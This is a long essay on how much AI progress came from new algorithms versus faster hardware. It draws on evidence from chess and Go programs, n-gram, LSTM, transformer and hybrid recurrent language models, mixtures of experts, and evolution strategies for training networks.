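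*Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes at length a comment in which Christiano draws his own conclusion from hippke's data. He uses Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, as his benchmark. He says modern software would have let a team win that championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computation, while modern hardware would have cut that spending more than a thousandfold. At 2015 playing strength, he says, software matters far more, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance".

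Hippke's method has several weaknesses. Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could search and worked out which old processor could have searched as many. Nobody ran it on a real 486, and hippke left it a gigabyte of memory, far more than such a machine would have had. However, more memory adds only a little strength, and hippke puts the error in the computation estimates at less than 50%, which is small compared with differences of a hundredfold or more. Comparing a program's rating with Kasparov's is also risky, because the program earned its rating against other programs. The 2021 comparison of the two Stockfish versions used only games of 30 seconds or less.

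It is also hard to say what counts as software. Christiano pointed out that developers use large computers to improve their programs, for example by playing enormous numbers of test games, so some of the knowledge in a modern program is a product of cheap computation. Stockfish 13 also contains a neural network, which took computation to train. A team in 1994 that had the idea for Stockfish but only the computers of the time would probably have produced a weaker program than the one hippke tested.

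Even so, the results contradict the strong reading of Sutton's essay that hippke mentions, in which clever algorithms contribute a factor of two at most. They contributed a factor of about 32 in the eight years between the two Stockfish versions. One commenter on Christiano's post described progress in chess programs before neural networks as a slow accumulation of narrow tricks, such as compact ways to store positions, better scoring rules and tables of openings and endgames. This looks much like the million hacks view on a small scale, with many special-purpose additions built around one general principle.

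Faster hardware also brings smaller and smaller gains. By hippke's estimate, doubling the speed of a very slow program adds about 300 rating points, but after ten more doublings the next one adds only about 30. So even steady progress needs exponential growth in computation. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds that progress in five areas of computing, including chess, depends on such growth.

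### Why Go needed new ideas

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. The game is hard for programs partly because there are so many possible moves, and partly because positions are hard to score. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by counting pieces, but in Go all stones are alike, and their value depends on whether their group will survive, which may not become clear until dozens of moves later. Alpha-beta search needs reasonable scores at the depth where it stops, and nobody could write a good scoring rule for Go.

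AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs had reached the level of a human beginner by 1987 at the latest and took another thirty years to surpass the best players. Much of the progress in between came from Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006. It avoids the scoring problem by playing a position out to the end, mostly with random moves, and recording who wins. One playout gives almost no information about the position, but if Black wins 600 of 1,000, the position is probably good for Black.

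The program starts each playout by following the most promising moves through the part of the tree it has already built. When it reaches a new position, it adds it to the tree, plays randomly from there to the end and updates the win counts of all the positions it passed through. A common rule is to pick the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those playouts it won, N is the number of playouts from the current position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves with few trials. Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 100 playouts. Move A won 48 of 80, which gives 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84. Move B won 10 of 20, which gives 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries B next, although A has the better record. If B keeps disappointing, its second term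 shrinks and the program goes back to A. A move with no trials has an unlimited second term, so the program tries all 250 at least once, but it spends most of its time on the good ones.

By 2012 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. In 2016 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, published AlphaGo, which added neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network, trained first on the moves of strong human players, suggests which moves are worth considering, so the program searches fewer moves in each position. A value network estimates who is likely to win from the board position, which means the program doesn't have to rely only on playouts. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and then in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

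Hardware also contributed. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* stresses how much stronger AlphaGo became with more hardware. But even the version that did not run on a large network of computers was well ahead of the best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen.

In a 2021 online discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to work out how much of the gain came from hardware. He measured strength in handicap stones, the extra stones that a weaker Go player receives. He said that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012. He attributed one of those stones to more computation during play. DeepMind's best program of 2017 was about eight stones stronger still, and after looking at the ratings again he guessed that it was about ten years ahead of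 the earlier trend. Yudkowsky was suspicious of the unit because he thought that someone looking back could always find a measure that made a jump look like steady progress.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Later that year, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) used Go to test how far computation can replace ideas. He was criticising Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, on how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy. The report assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a fixed task every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that, if so, the technology of 2006 should be able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. He clearly thought it could not. In his view, progress comes from new approaches that use computation differently, and assuming a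 smooth rate of improvement hides this.

By a rough estimate from the figures above, the Go programs of 2006 would have needed about 16 million times the computation to match the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. If programs improved by one stone a year, those of 2006 were six stones weaker than those of 2012 and about ten and a half weaker than that AlphaGo. DeepMind equated one stone with 230 rating points, which makes the gap about 2,400 points. If each doubling of computation added 100 points, as people once estimated for chess, 16 times the computation would add only 400. Closing the gap would take 24 doublings, and more if the gains shrank.

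Yudkowsky is almost certainly right, then, if "the technology of 2006" means the Go programs of that year. But backpropagation, convolutional networks and Monte Carlo tree search were also available in 2006. One commenter on Christiano's chess question argued that modern Go programs are strong mainly because faster hardware made neural networks practical, and that the algorithms come from comparatively old research. Cireşan's digit networks lend this some support, since they needed a graphics card and very little new theory. Someone would still have had to think of combining the parts, though, and nobody seems to have tried training such networks with the techniques of 2006, which might take far more than 16 times the computation.

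The same commenter gave the example of KataGo, a free Go program that plays like a strong amateur on a single processor core, even with only one playout per move. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters of computers. KataGo needs little computation during a game because its developers used a great deal of it to train the program beforehand.

Most of the replies to Yudkowsky defended the importance of hardware without claiming that old programs could match AlphaGo. The researcher Mark Xu proposed that every algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range in which extra computation makes it noticeably better. Past that range the gains fall off steeply, and new algorithms help mainly by extending it. On this account, progress still came mostly from hardware, although new algorithms were needed to use it. Vanessa Kosoy had doubted that alpha-beta search could match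 AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in computation. She took Xu to mean that somebody always finds the best algorithm soon after the hardware for it arrives, and that performance then rises smoothly with computation. She found the smooth rise suspicious because she saw no reason why one curve should hold across very different algorithms.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, had argued in the comment that started this exchange that hardware progress causes some software progress. Cheap computation allows more experiments, he said, and makes it more attractive to develop algorithms that need a lot of it. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended Cotra's report as a rough upper limit on how long such an AI would take to arrive, which a better method might beat, but he did not discuss the Go example.

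Xu's account fits chess and Go reasonably well. Alpha-beta search kept improving at chess until it passed the best humans, but at Go it stopped improving much while it was still far weaker than they were. In 1990, though, someone who had only alpha-beta search could not have predicted from its chess results how good it would get at Go.

### Search and networks together

Stockfish, the strongest chess program, still uses alpha-beta search. Since version 12, released in 2020, it has scored positions with a small neural network. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so Stockfish can update its previous calculation instead of starting again, and ordinary processors can score millions of positions a second. Its main rival, Leela Chess Zero, follows the design of AlphaGo's successors. It runs a much larger network on graphics processors and examines far fewer positions. In hippke's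 tests, slow hardware weakened Leela more than Stockfish 8, and Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000. A programmer who thought of Leela's design in the 1990s would therefore have had little reason to prefer it.

In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder (2026) ranks Leela directly behind Stockfish. Schröder wrote Rebel, which won no games against Stockfish in hippke's test. He notes that Stockfish beat Leela in each of the last six finals of TCEC, the main championship for chess programs, but asks whether the contest is fair, since Stockfish can use up to 512 processor threads while Leela has eight graphics cards. Another forum member replied that no fair configuration exists, and Schröder agreed.

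## Language models: word counts, recurrent networks and the transformer

A language model is a program that estimates which word will come next in a text. Researchers have mainly used three designs: counts of word sequences, recurrent neural networks and transformers. Recurrent networks process a text one word at a time, and transformers largely replaced them after 2017. Researchers have since given both older designs far more data and computation than their inventors could have used. Word counts improved a good deal, but not enough to compete on their own. Some of the largest models now use recurrent networks again, but only after researchers changed the part that had made them slow to train.

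### Counting words

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. An n-gram model checks how often the last few words occurred in its training text, and how often each candidate word came after them:

P(word | context) = count(context + word) / count(context).

Suppose the training text consists of "the cat sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the chair" and "the dog slept on the mat". The context "on the" occurs three times, twice before "mat", so the model gives "mat" a probability of 2/3. With the longer context "sat on the", the probability is 1/2. After "slept on the", "chair" gets a probability of zero, because that sequence never occurred. After "the dog sat on the", the formula gives 0/0, so the model can't assign a probability to any word. A common remedy, called backoff, is to drop words from the start of the context until the program finds a match.

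Word-count models improve only slowly with more text. A language with 50,000 words has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences, so a collection of five trillion words can contain at most one in 60 billion of them. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but each additional word of context still multiplies the possibilities. The counts also treat each word as unrelated to all others, so counts for "cat" don't help the model predict what follows "dog". A neural network learns to represent the two words by similar lists of numbers, so much of what it learns about one carries over to the other.

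*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest n-gram model so far, built from five trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). A conventional table of five-token sequences would take up 28 terabytes for a collection of only 1.4 trillion tokens. The model instead uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last. Counting takes about 20 milliseconds however long the phrase is. The model can therefore use the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs anywhere in the collection to predict the next token.

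The team tested this on human-written text, using counts from 360 billion tokens. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The model was correct 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a five-token model using the same data. When at least the 15 preceding tokens had a match in the data, accuracy rose above 75%. The model was good at completing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts.

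These results do not support the idea that n-grams failed for lack of computation. Liu and colleagues mention that researchers had already counted five-word sequences in two trillion tokens in 2007, when neural language models were still tiny. N-grams therefore had data on this scale first. The improvement from 29 to 47% came from longer contexts, which needed a better lookup method more than a faster machine. One computer with 128 processor cores built the index for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days.

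The counts are more useful in combination with a neural network. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two predictions,

P = λ·P(counts) + (1 − λ)·P(network),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. They measured the result by its perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Llama-2 70B, a network with 70 billion weights, had a perplexity of 4.65 alone and 3.95 with the counts. A version with 13 billion weights improved from 5.43 to 4.42, which is better than the larger network alone. Within each family of networks, larger ones generally gained less.

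But lower perplexity did not mean better writing. The combined model uses the older method as a very large memory for a neural model. In preliminary experiments, it sometimes chose a completely irrelevant token, and the text then drifted off topic. Liu and colleagues concluded that the combined model was not ready to replace neural models.

### Recurrent networks and the transformer

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the text, a list of numbers called its state. At each word it computes a new state from the old state and the new word, so in principle it can use information from any earlier word. It is hard to train because backpropagation has to send the error signal back through one step for every word. In early recurrent networks the signal soon vanished, as it did in deep networks with sigmoid units.

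Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution in 1997, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its main equation is

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t),

where c(t) is the content of a memory cell after word t, and g(t) is new content that the network might add. The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old content to keep and how much of the new to let in. If f is 0.99 at every word, 37% of the original content is still there after 100 words. If f is 0.5, practically nothing is left. The network learns how to set its gates from the text itself.

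An LSTM sets its gates according to the current word and its own output for the previous word, so it cannot start on word 500 until it has finished word 499. A graphics processor can train an LSTM on many texts at once, but it cannot process the words within one text in parallel. Long texts therefore take a long time however many processing units the chip has.

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, removes this restriction. Its central operation, attention, started as an addition to recurrent networks, as *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) points out. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current word's query with the keys of that word and all earlier ones, giving each word a score s. It then calculates eˢ for each word and divides it by the total to get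 that word's share. Finally, it averages the values, weighting each by its word's share. If three words have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first contributes about 79% of the average and the other two split the rest equally.

A transformer can process each word without waiting for the result at the previous one. In training, the whole text is known in advance, so the program can handle every position at once in a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very efficiently. When a transformer writes, it still produces one word at a time. The drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from about 500,000 for 1,000 words to about 50 million for 10,000.

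### A gap that grows with scale

The transformer won partly because it runs fast on graphics processors. It also gets more out of each arithmetic operation than an LSTM, and this advantage increases with the amount of computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss because they estimated that no model could remove that part.

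The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reduce the remaining loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. In both designs, the remaining loss falls roughly in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, where C is the computation, but the exponent a is larger for the transformer. With the team's exponent of 0.093 for the transformer, going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times as much computation. The same reduction takes the LSTM about 100 times as much.

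Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend. They estimated the gap at about 77 times for the computing budgets of 2017. For 2023 budgets, around 10²² operations, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. All the improvements in method since 2012 that they could account for came to a factor of 3,360. Because these factors multiply, comparing their logarithms is fairer, and the switch accounts for 72% of the total on that scale.

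The gain from most of the other improvements did not depend much on scale. The team built a "retro" transformer by undoing four changes made after 2017, and it was less efficient than the modern one by about the same factor at every size they tested. At small scale, all the tested improvements together, including the transformer itself, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

Christiano suspected this of chess programs, and language models are a clearer case. A researcher with a small machine would have found the transformer moderately better than the LSTM and would have had little reason to expect a several-hundredfold gap. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. If so, well-run small experiments may have led researchers to reject sound ideas.

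Cheap computation had the opposite effect on the LSTM itself, which was most competitive when computers were slow and fell further behind as they got faster.

The larger figures are uncertain because they extend a trend from networks with at most 29 million weights to many thousands of times more computation. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change them a lot. The team also found very little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale transformers. They accept that better settings could narrow the gap.

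### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

The LSTM's other handicap, its slow training, turned out to be fairly easy to remove. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, made the gates depend only on the current word and no longer on the previous output. Each step then has the form

v(t) = a(t)·v(t−1) + b(t),

and the program can compute every a and b in advance. Two such steps in a row combine into one:

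v(2) = a(2)a(1)·v(0) + [a(2)b(1) + b(2)].

The result has the same form as a single step, so processors can combine many neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A text of 4,096 words takes 12 rounds instead of 4,096 steps. This procedure, called a parallel scan, dates back to at least 1990, seven years before the LSTM.

On texts of 4,096 tokens, the simplified LSTM trained 1,361 times as fast per step as the original. That figure exaggerates the practical benefit, since the team wrote both versions in ordinary code and did not use the highly optimised LSTM that comes with standard software. The simplification also means the network needs more than one layer to do well on a test that requires copying selected items from a sequence. Its accuracy rose from 38% with one layer to 86% with two and 96% with three, because the gates in the upper layers can respond to what the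 lower ones have collected from earlier in the sequence.

On the works of Shakespeare, the simplified LSTM reached a loss of 1.555, compared with 1.547 for a transformer, and needed 625 training steps instead of 2,000. Feng and colleagues expected this to hold for larger networks but could not test it because they had only older graphics processors. Given what Gundlach and colleagues found, a near-tie on one small text collection is weak evidence about large models.

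Hochreiter's group in Linz has run much larger tests. Its xLSTM, introduced in 2024, also drops the dependence on the previous output, and it replaces each memory cell with a table of numbers. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, including Hochreiter, trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion weights. For the same amount of computation, the xLSTM always had the lower loss. They suggest this is because the xLSTM uses less computation than attention to combine information across a text, which leaves more for a larger network.

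Three of the five authors work at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM code. The paper compares only loss, not performance on tasks, and its transformer follows a 2023 design that others have since improved on. Still, across hundreds of runs spanning almost five orders of magnitude of computation, the recurrent network did not fall behind the transformer as the LSTM did.

Is the xLSTM still the old idea? It keeps the gates and the running memory, but it retrieves information from its table with a query, as attention does. The two designs have in fact converged from both sides. If attention uses the plain score q·k as a word's weight instead of eˢ, the sum over all earlier words can be rearranged:

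Σ (q·kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q.

The part in brackets does not involve the query, so the program can keep it as a running total and update it at each word. This makes the program a recurrent network. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) contains a formal version of this result.

A recurrent layer's running total stays the same size however long the text is. In the 7-billion-weight models that *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares, a recurrent layer stores about one megabyte. A standard attention layer stores 512 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, because it keeps the keys and values of every token. The attention layer can therefore look up an exact detail that a recurrent layer may have overwritten.

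Merrill and colleagues demonstrated the difference with small networks and short pieces of program code. When the network had to retrieve one entry from a long list, the transformer was almost perfect and the recurrent network got worse as the list grew. When it had to follow a long series of changes to a variable, the results were reversed. A hybrid with both kinds of layer could do both tasks, as well as a combined task at which each of the others failed. The hybrid's success depended on one small change to the recurrent layers, which lets an update reverse the sign of stored numbers instead of only shrinking them. Without that change, accuracy on the hardest version of the combined task fell to 57%.

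They then trained a full-sized hybrid, with three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and compared it with a transformer of almost the same size and training recipe. The hybrid reached the transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. It reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. From smaller runs, they project that a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. Here the advantage of the partly recurrent design grows with scale, although the 70-billion figure is again an extrapolation.

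Commercial developers have drawn the same conclusion. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use a method called Kimi Delta Attention. Despite the name, these layers are recurrent. SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, describes a fixed-size state that the program overwrites at each step. The other 24 layers use attention. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and at its release no larger model was available for anyone to download. In its November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot changed the attention layers but kept all 69 recurrent ones.

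The revival claim holds up fairly well here. A principle from the 1990s that most of the field had dropped works at the largest scale. But the 1997 network would not have reached that scale on faster machines alone, because its training could not make use of them. Researchers had to give up part of the original design to fit the hardware.

### The hardware lottery

Computers have therefore sped up unevenly. Graphics processors made matrix multiplication enormously faster, but sped up other kinds of calculation much less. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

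Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that was held back for decades by unsuitable hardware and then succeeded when suitable hardware arrived. Ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s handled instructions more or less one at a time and had a narrow channel to memory, so they were poorly suited to multiplying the large matrices that neural networks use. Most of the special AI machines of that period were built for symbolic programs. It was an accident that graphics processors suited neural networks so well. Hooker cites a 2012 project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

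Her example of a possible present-day loser is the capsule network, which Hinton and two colleagues proposed for vision in 2017. A capsule is a group of units that describes one part of an object, including properties such as its position and angle. Each capsule predicts the output of capsules in the next layer, and the network strengthens the connections whose predictions agree. For instance, the capsules for an eye and a mouth should predict the same position for the face. Capsule networks were meant to handle rotated objects and the way parts make up wholes, which convolutional networks handle poorly.

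Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors. In a 2019 paper that Hooker discusses, Barham and Isard found that the networks run very badly on graphics processors and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, because the step that checks for agreement is not an ordinary matrix multiplication. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers.

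This example shows that an idea can fail to benefit from most of the growth in computation. Capsule networks may simply be a worse idea, and Hooker acknowledges how hard it is to know what would have happened with different hardware. But an old method hasn't been fairly tested on modern machines unless it can run efficiently on them.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the LSTM would have lost to the transformer even on a chip that suited both equally well. They counted arithmetic operations, not hours, so the gap they found excludes the transformer's better fit with graphics processors. The hardware lottery may still have had an indirect effect, because researchers put more work into improving a design that runs fast. Its results are also less final than its name suggests, since the parallel scan brought recurrent networks back without a new chip.

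### Mixtures of experts

Large models have revived another old idea. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a network made of several smaller ones, called experts, and another network that sets how much each expert contributes for a given input. They trained it to tell vowels apart. Different experts learned different parts of the task, so learning one part interfered less with learning the others.

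In a modern language model, the experts are blocks within a layer. A small router scores every expert for each token and passes the token only to those with the highest scores. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in such a layer and uses 16 of them for each token (Kimi, 2026, *Open Frontier Intelligence*). Of its 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion are active at a time. Using all the weights for every token would take about 27 times as much computation.

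This is much less than a 27-fold gain over an ordinary network, because weights used for few tokens contribute less than weights used for every token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier research that training computation falls by about a factor of two. They assume this reduction is the same at all scales, but acknowledge that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may change that.

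A factor of two matters far more to a company spending many millions of dollars on a single training run than to someone training a small network. In 1991 there was also little computation to save, because a handful of tiny experts could all run on every input. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design from GShard, a 2020 Google model with more than 600 billion weights and two active experts per token, to models with over a trillion weights.

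Unlike capsule networks, mixtures of experts became common even though they are awkward to run on the hardware. The experts together are too large for one chip, so tokens have to move between chips, and if the router sends too many to one expert, the other chips sit idle. Kimi recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips with fast connections between them, and developed a new method for spreading tokens evenly across the experts. Few research groups could have afforded to test whether mixtures of experts were worth these difficulties.

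## Simulated evolution as a way to build programs and networks

Recurrent networks and mixtures of experts still rely on backpropagation. An older family of methods imitates natural selection instead. A program makes random changes to a candidate solution, tests the results and keeps what works best. Nobody has to know what a good solution looks like, as long as a computer can score each attempt. These methods need enormous numbers of attempts, so they are good candidates for revival on faster machines. We can also ask whether a computer could use them to find the brain's mechanisms the way evolution did.

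### Evolution strategies and genetic programming

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in Berlin in the 1960s and 1970s, at first without a computer. In one experiment, Rechenberg put a plate with five hinges in a wind tunnel. Each hinge had 51 settings, so the plate could take about 345 million shapes. He changed the settings at random, measured the drag and kept each new shape that reduced it. After a few hundred trials the plate was almost flat, and a flat plate has the least drag.

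Genetic programming applies the same idea to computer programs. John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* (1992) gives the standard account, which treats a program as a tree. The formula x·(x + 1), for example, is a multiplication with two branches, x and x + 1. The computer starts with hundreds or thousands of random trees, scores each one and breeds the best by swapping branches between them. If it replaces the 1 in x·(x + 1) with the branch x·x from another tree, it gets x·(x + x·x).

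Koza expected genetic programming to benefit from faster hardware, and he tracked its results as his computers improved. Between 1987 and 2002 his group used five computer systems, the last about 14,000 times as fast as the first. Over that time the results progressed from solutions to textbook exercises to electronic circuits that matched recently patented inventions. This is decent evidence for the claim that cheap computation would revive old AI ideas, though Koza's group was also getting better at using the method. But genetic programming never became a way to write ordinary software. A small random change to a network's weights usually changes its behaviour slightly, whereas a random change to a program usually breaks it or does nothing. The programs' scores are therefore little help in finding better programs, and the problem gets worse as programs get longer.

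### Estimating a gradient from random trials

Rechenberg's first method compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. The version that researchers now use on neural networks averages over all the trials instead. For each trial, the program draws a list e of random numbers, one for each weight, multiplies it by a small step size s, adds the result to the weights w and measures the score F. Then

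gradient ≈ (1/s) × average of F(w + s·e)·e.

The gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Backpropagation calculates it directly, and this formula estimates it from scores alone.

Suppose a network has two weights, both zero, and its score is the value of the first. To keep the arithmetic easy, let each random number be +1 or −1. A trial with e = (+1, +1) scores s and contributes (1, 1) to the average. A trial with e = (−1, +1) scores −s and contributes (1, −1). The average of the two is (1, 0), so the update raises the first weight and leaves the second unchanged, as it should.

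Two trials rarely cancel exactly. Every trial contributes 1 for the first weight, but +1 or −1 at random for the second, so after N trials the second weight's average is typically off by about 1/√N. If the network has d weights and only the first matters, the errors in the other d − 1 add up to a sideways movement of length √((d − 1)/N). With 100 trials, this is as long as the useful movement if there are 101 weights, and ten times as long if there are 10,001. To keep the sideways movement constant, the number of trials has to grow in proportion to the number of weights.

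The method's great advantage is that it is easy to spread over many machines. Each machine can test its own random change without waiting for the others. If every machine has the seeds of the others' random number generators, it can reconstruct their changes, so each machine only has to send out its score, a single number. Machines that share backpropagation normally have to exchange a number for every weight.

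In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated human figure to walk. Training took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores, so 80 times as many cores made it about 66 times as fast. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that a rival reinforcement learning method took about 10 hours on 32 cores. Each of the three runs used roughly 200 to 320 core-hours, so evolution strategies needed only somewhat less computation than the rival method, but could spread it across far more cores at once.

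The team also trained networks on 51 Atari games, for about an hour each on 720 cores. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28 than the rival method had in published results after a day's training. They used about three times as many frames of play but roughly the same computation, because they skip backpropagation. Evolution strategies were unreliable until the team added a recent technique that made the networks more sensitive to small differences in the image.

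Larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones, which seems to contradict the example above. Salimans and colleagues explain that the difficulty depends on how many directions matter to the score, which can be far fewer than the number of weights. For example, feeding a network every input twice doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder.

### Tuning language models with 30 trials per step

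In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to train language models with only 30 trials per step, although the formula still looks discouraging for models with billions of weights. They started from seven finished models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and trained them further on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat every version of reinforcement learning they tested on all seven models. A model with 3 billion weights went from solving 10.0% of puzzles to 60.5%, compared with 43.8% for the best reinforcement learning run.

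Other groups found the two methods closer. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared them on two small models and four tasks. Reinforcement learning did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points. Both this study and the first tested the same 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown, but the best reinforcement learning score was 31.0% in the first study and 56.4% in this one, so differences in set-up apparently mattered more than the choice of method. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found evolution strategies ahead by 1.5 to 5.2 points on all four of its tasks. An improved variant, described in *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), practically ties with reinforcement learning on school mathematics, at 73.5% against 73.3%.

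The formula for noise is correct, but 30 trials can still be enough because most movement in irrelevant directions doesn't harm a trained language model. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), several of whose authors worked on the original study, applies the formula to 7 billion weights and 30 trials. For every unit that the model moves in a useful direction, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones.

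They also found that, for much of training, the model kept improving even though all 30 changed versions of it scored worse than it did. With so many weights, the random changes all have almost exactly the same length, so they do roughly the same amount of general damage. The differences between their scores therefore still show which directions are better. Averaging keeps the useful part of each change and shrinks the rest. When the team instead followed only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down to the same size, the model improved less. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found a sharper contrast when it compared averaging with keeping only the best offspring on an artificial problem. Keeping only the best never found the solution once 32 or more weights mattered, while averaging usually still worked with 128.

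So the part of the old recipe that sounds most like natural selection, keeping the best, is the part that scales badly.

Another part of the explanation is where the search starts. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tried an even cruder method. They made thousands of random changes to a trained model, kept the 50 best versions and combined their answers by voting. With equal computation for training, this mostly matched or beat both reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, although running 50 models takes 50 times as much computation as running one, and part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. The share of random changes that helped was higher in larger models. Around an untrained network, helpful changes are so rare that random guessing is hopeless. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a matching pattern. A model with 0.5 billion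 weights needed at least 32 trials per step to keep improving, but for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, 16 trials worked nearly as well as 64.

In these experiments, then, backpropagation had already done most of the optimization. It had produced a model with many better versions close to it, and almost any search could find some of them.

The irrelevant changes to the weights also make the model worse at other tasks. Hoy and colleagues found that the total change in the weights was 87 to 107 times as large with evolution as with reinforcement learning. After they trained the model on four tasks in turn with evolution, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly. Abdi and colleagues saw performance on an older task drop by about 10%, and the decline continued after the model had stopped improving at the new task.

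### Training a network from scratch

A harder test is to start from random weights. Each trial then has to take little computation, but ordinary evolution strategies run badly on graphics processors because every trial needs its own full set of changed weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to the hardware. It generates the changes to a table of weights by multiplying two lists of random numbers together, rather than drawing a separate number for every weight. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The processor can then do the main multiplication with the shared weights for all trials together and add a quick correction for each. For networks with a billion weights and many trials, training became about a hundred times as fast.

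Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the shortcut increases the random variation in the estimate by only 0.098% for a table of that size.

Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a small recurrent language model from scratch, with 1,048,576 trials per step. The model's weights were whole numbers between about −127 and 127, which suits cheap hardware but makes backpropagation awkward. It ended with a loss of 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation. Large language models get below one bit per character. Training the recurrent model took about 180 times as many processor-hours as training the transformer. The transformer was not a strong baseline, because it was trained with the simplest form of gradient step, without refinements such as Adam.

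A factor of 180 for such a tiny model makes it unlikely that evolution strategies will replace backpropagation for training large models from scratch. They may still be worth using when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, or for programs with parts that backpropagation can't send an error signal through.

### Language models as a source of mutations

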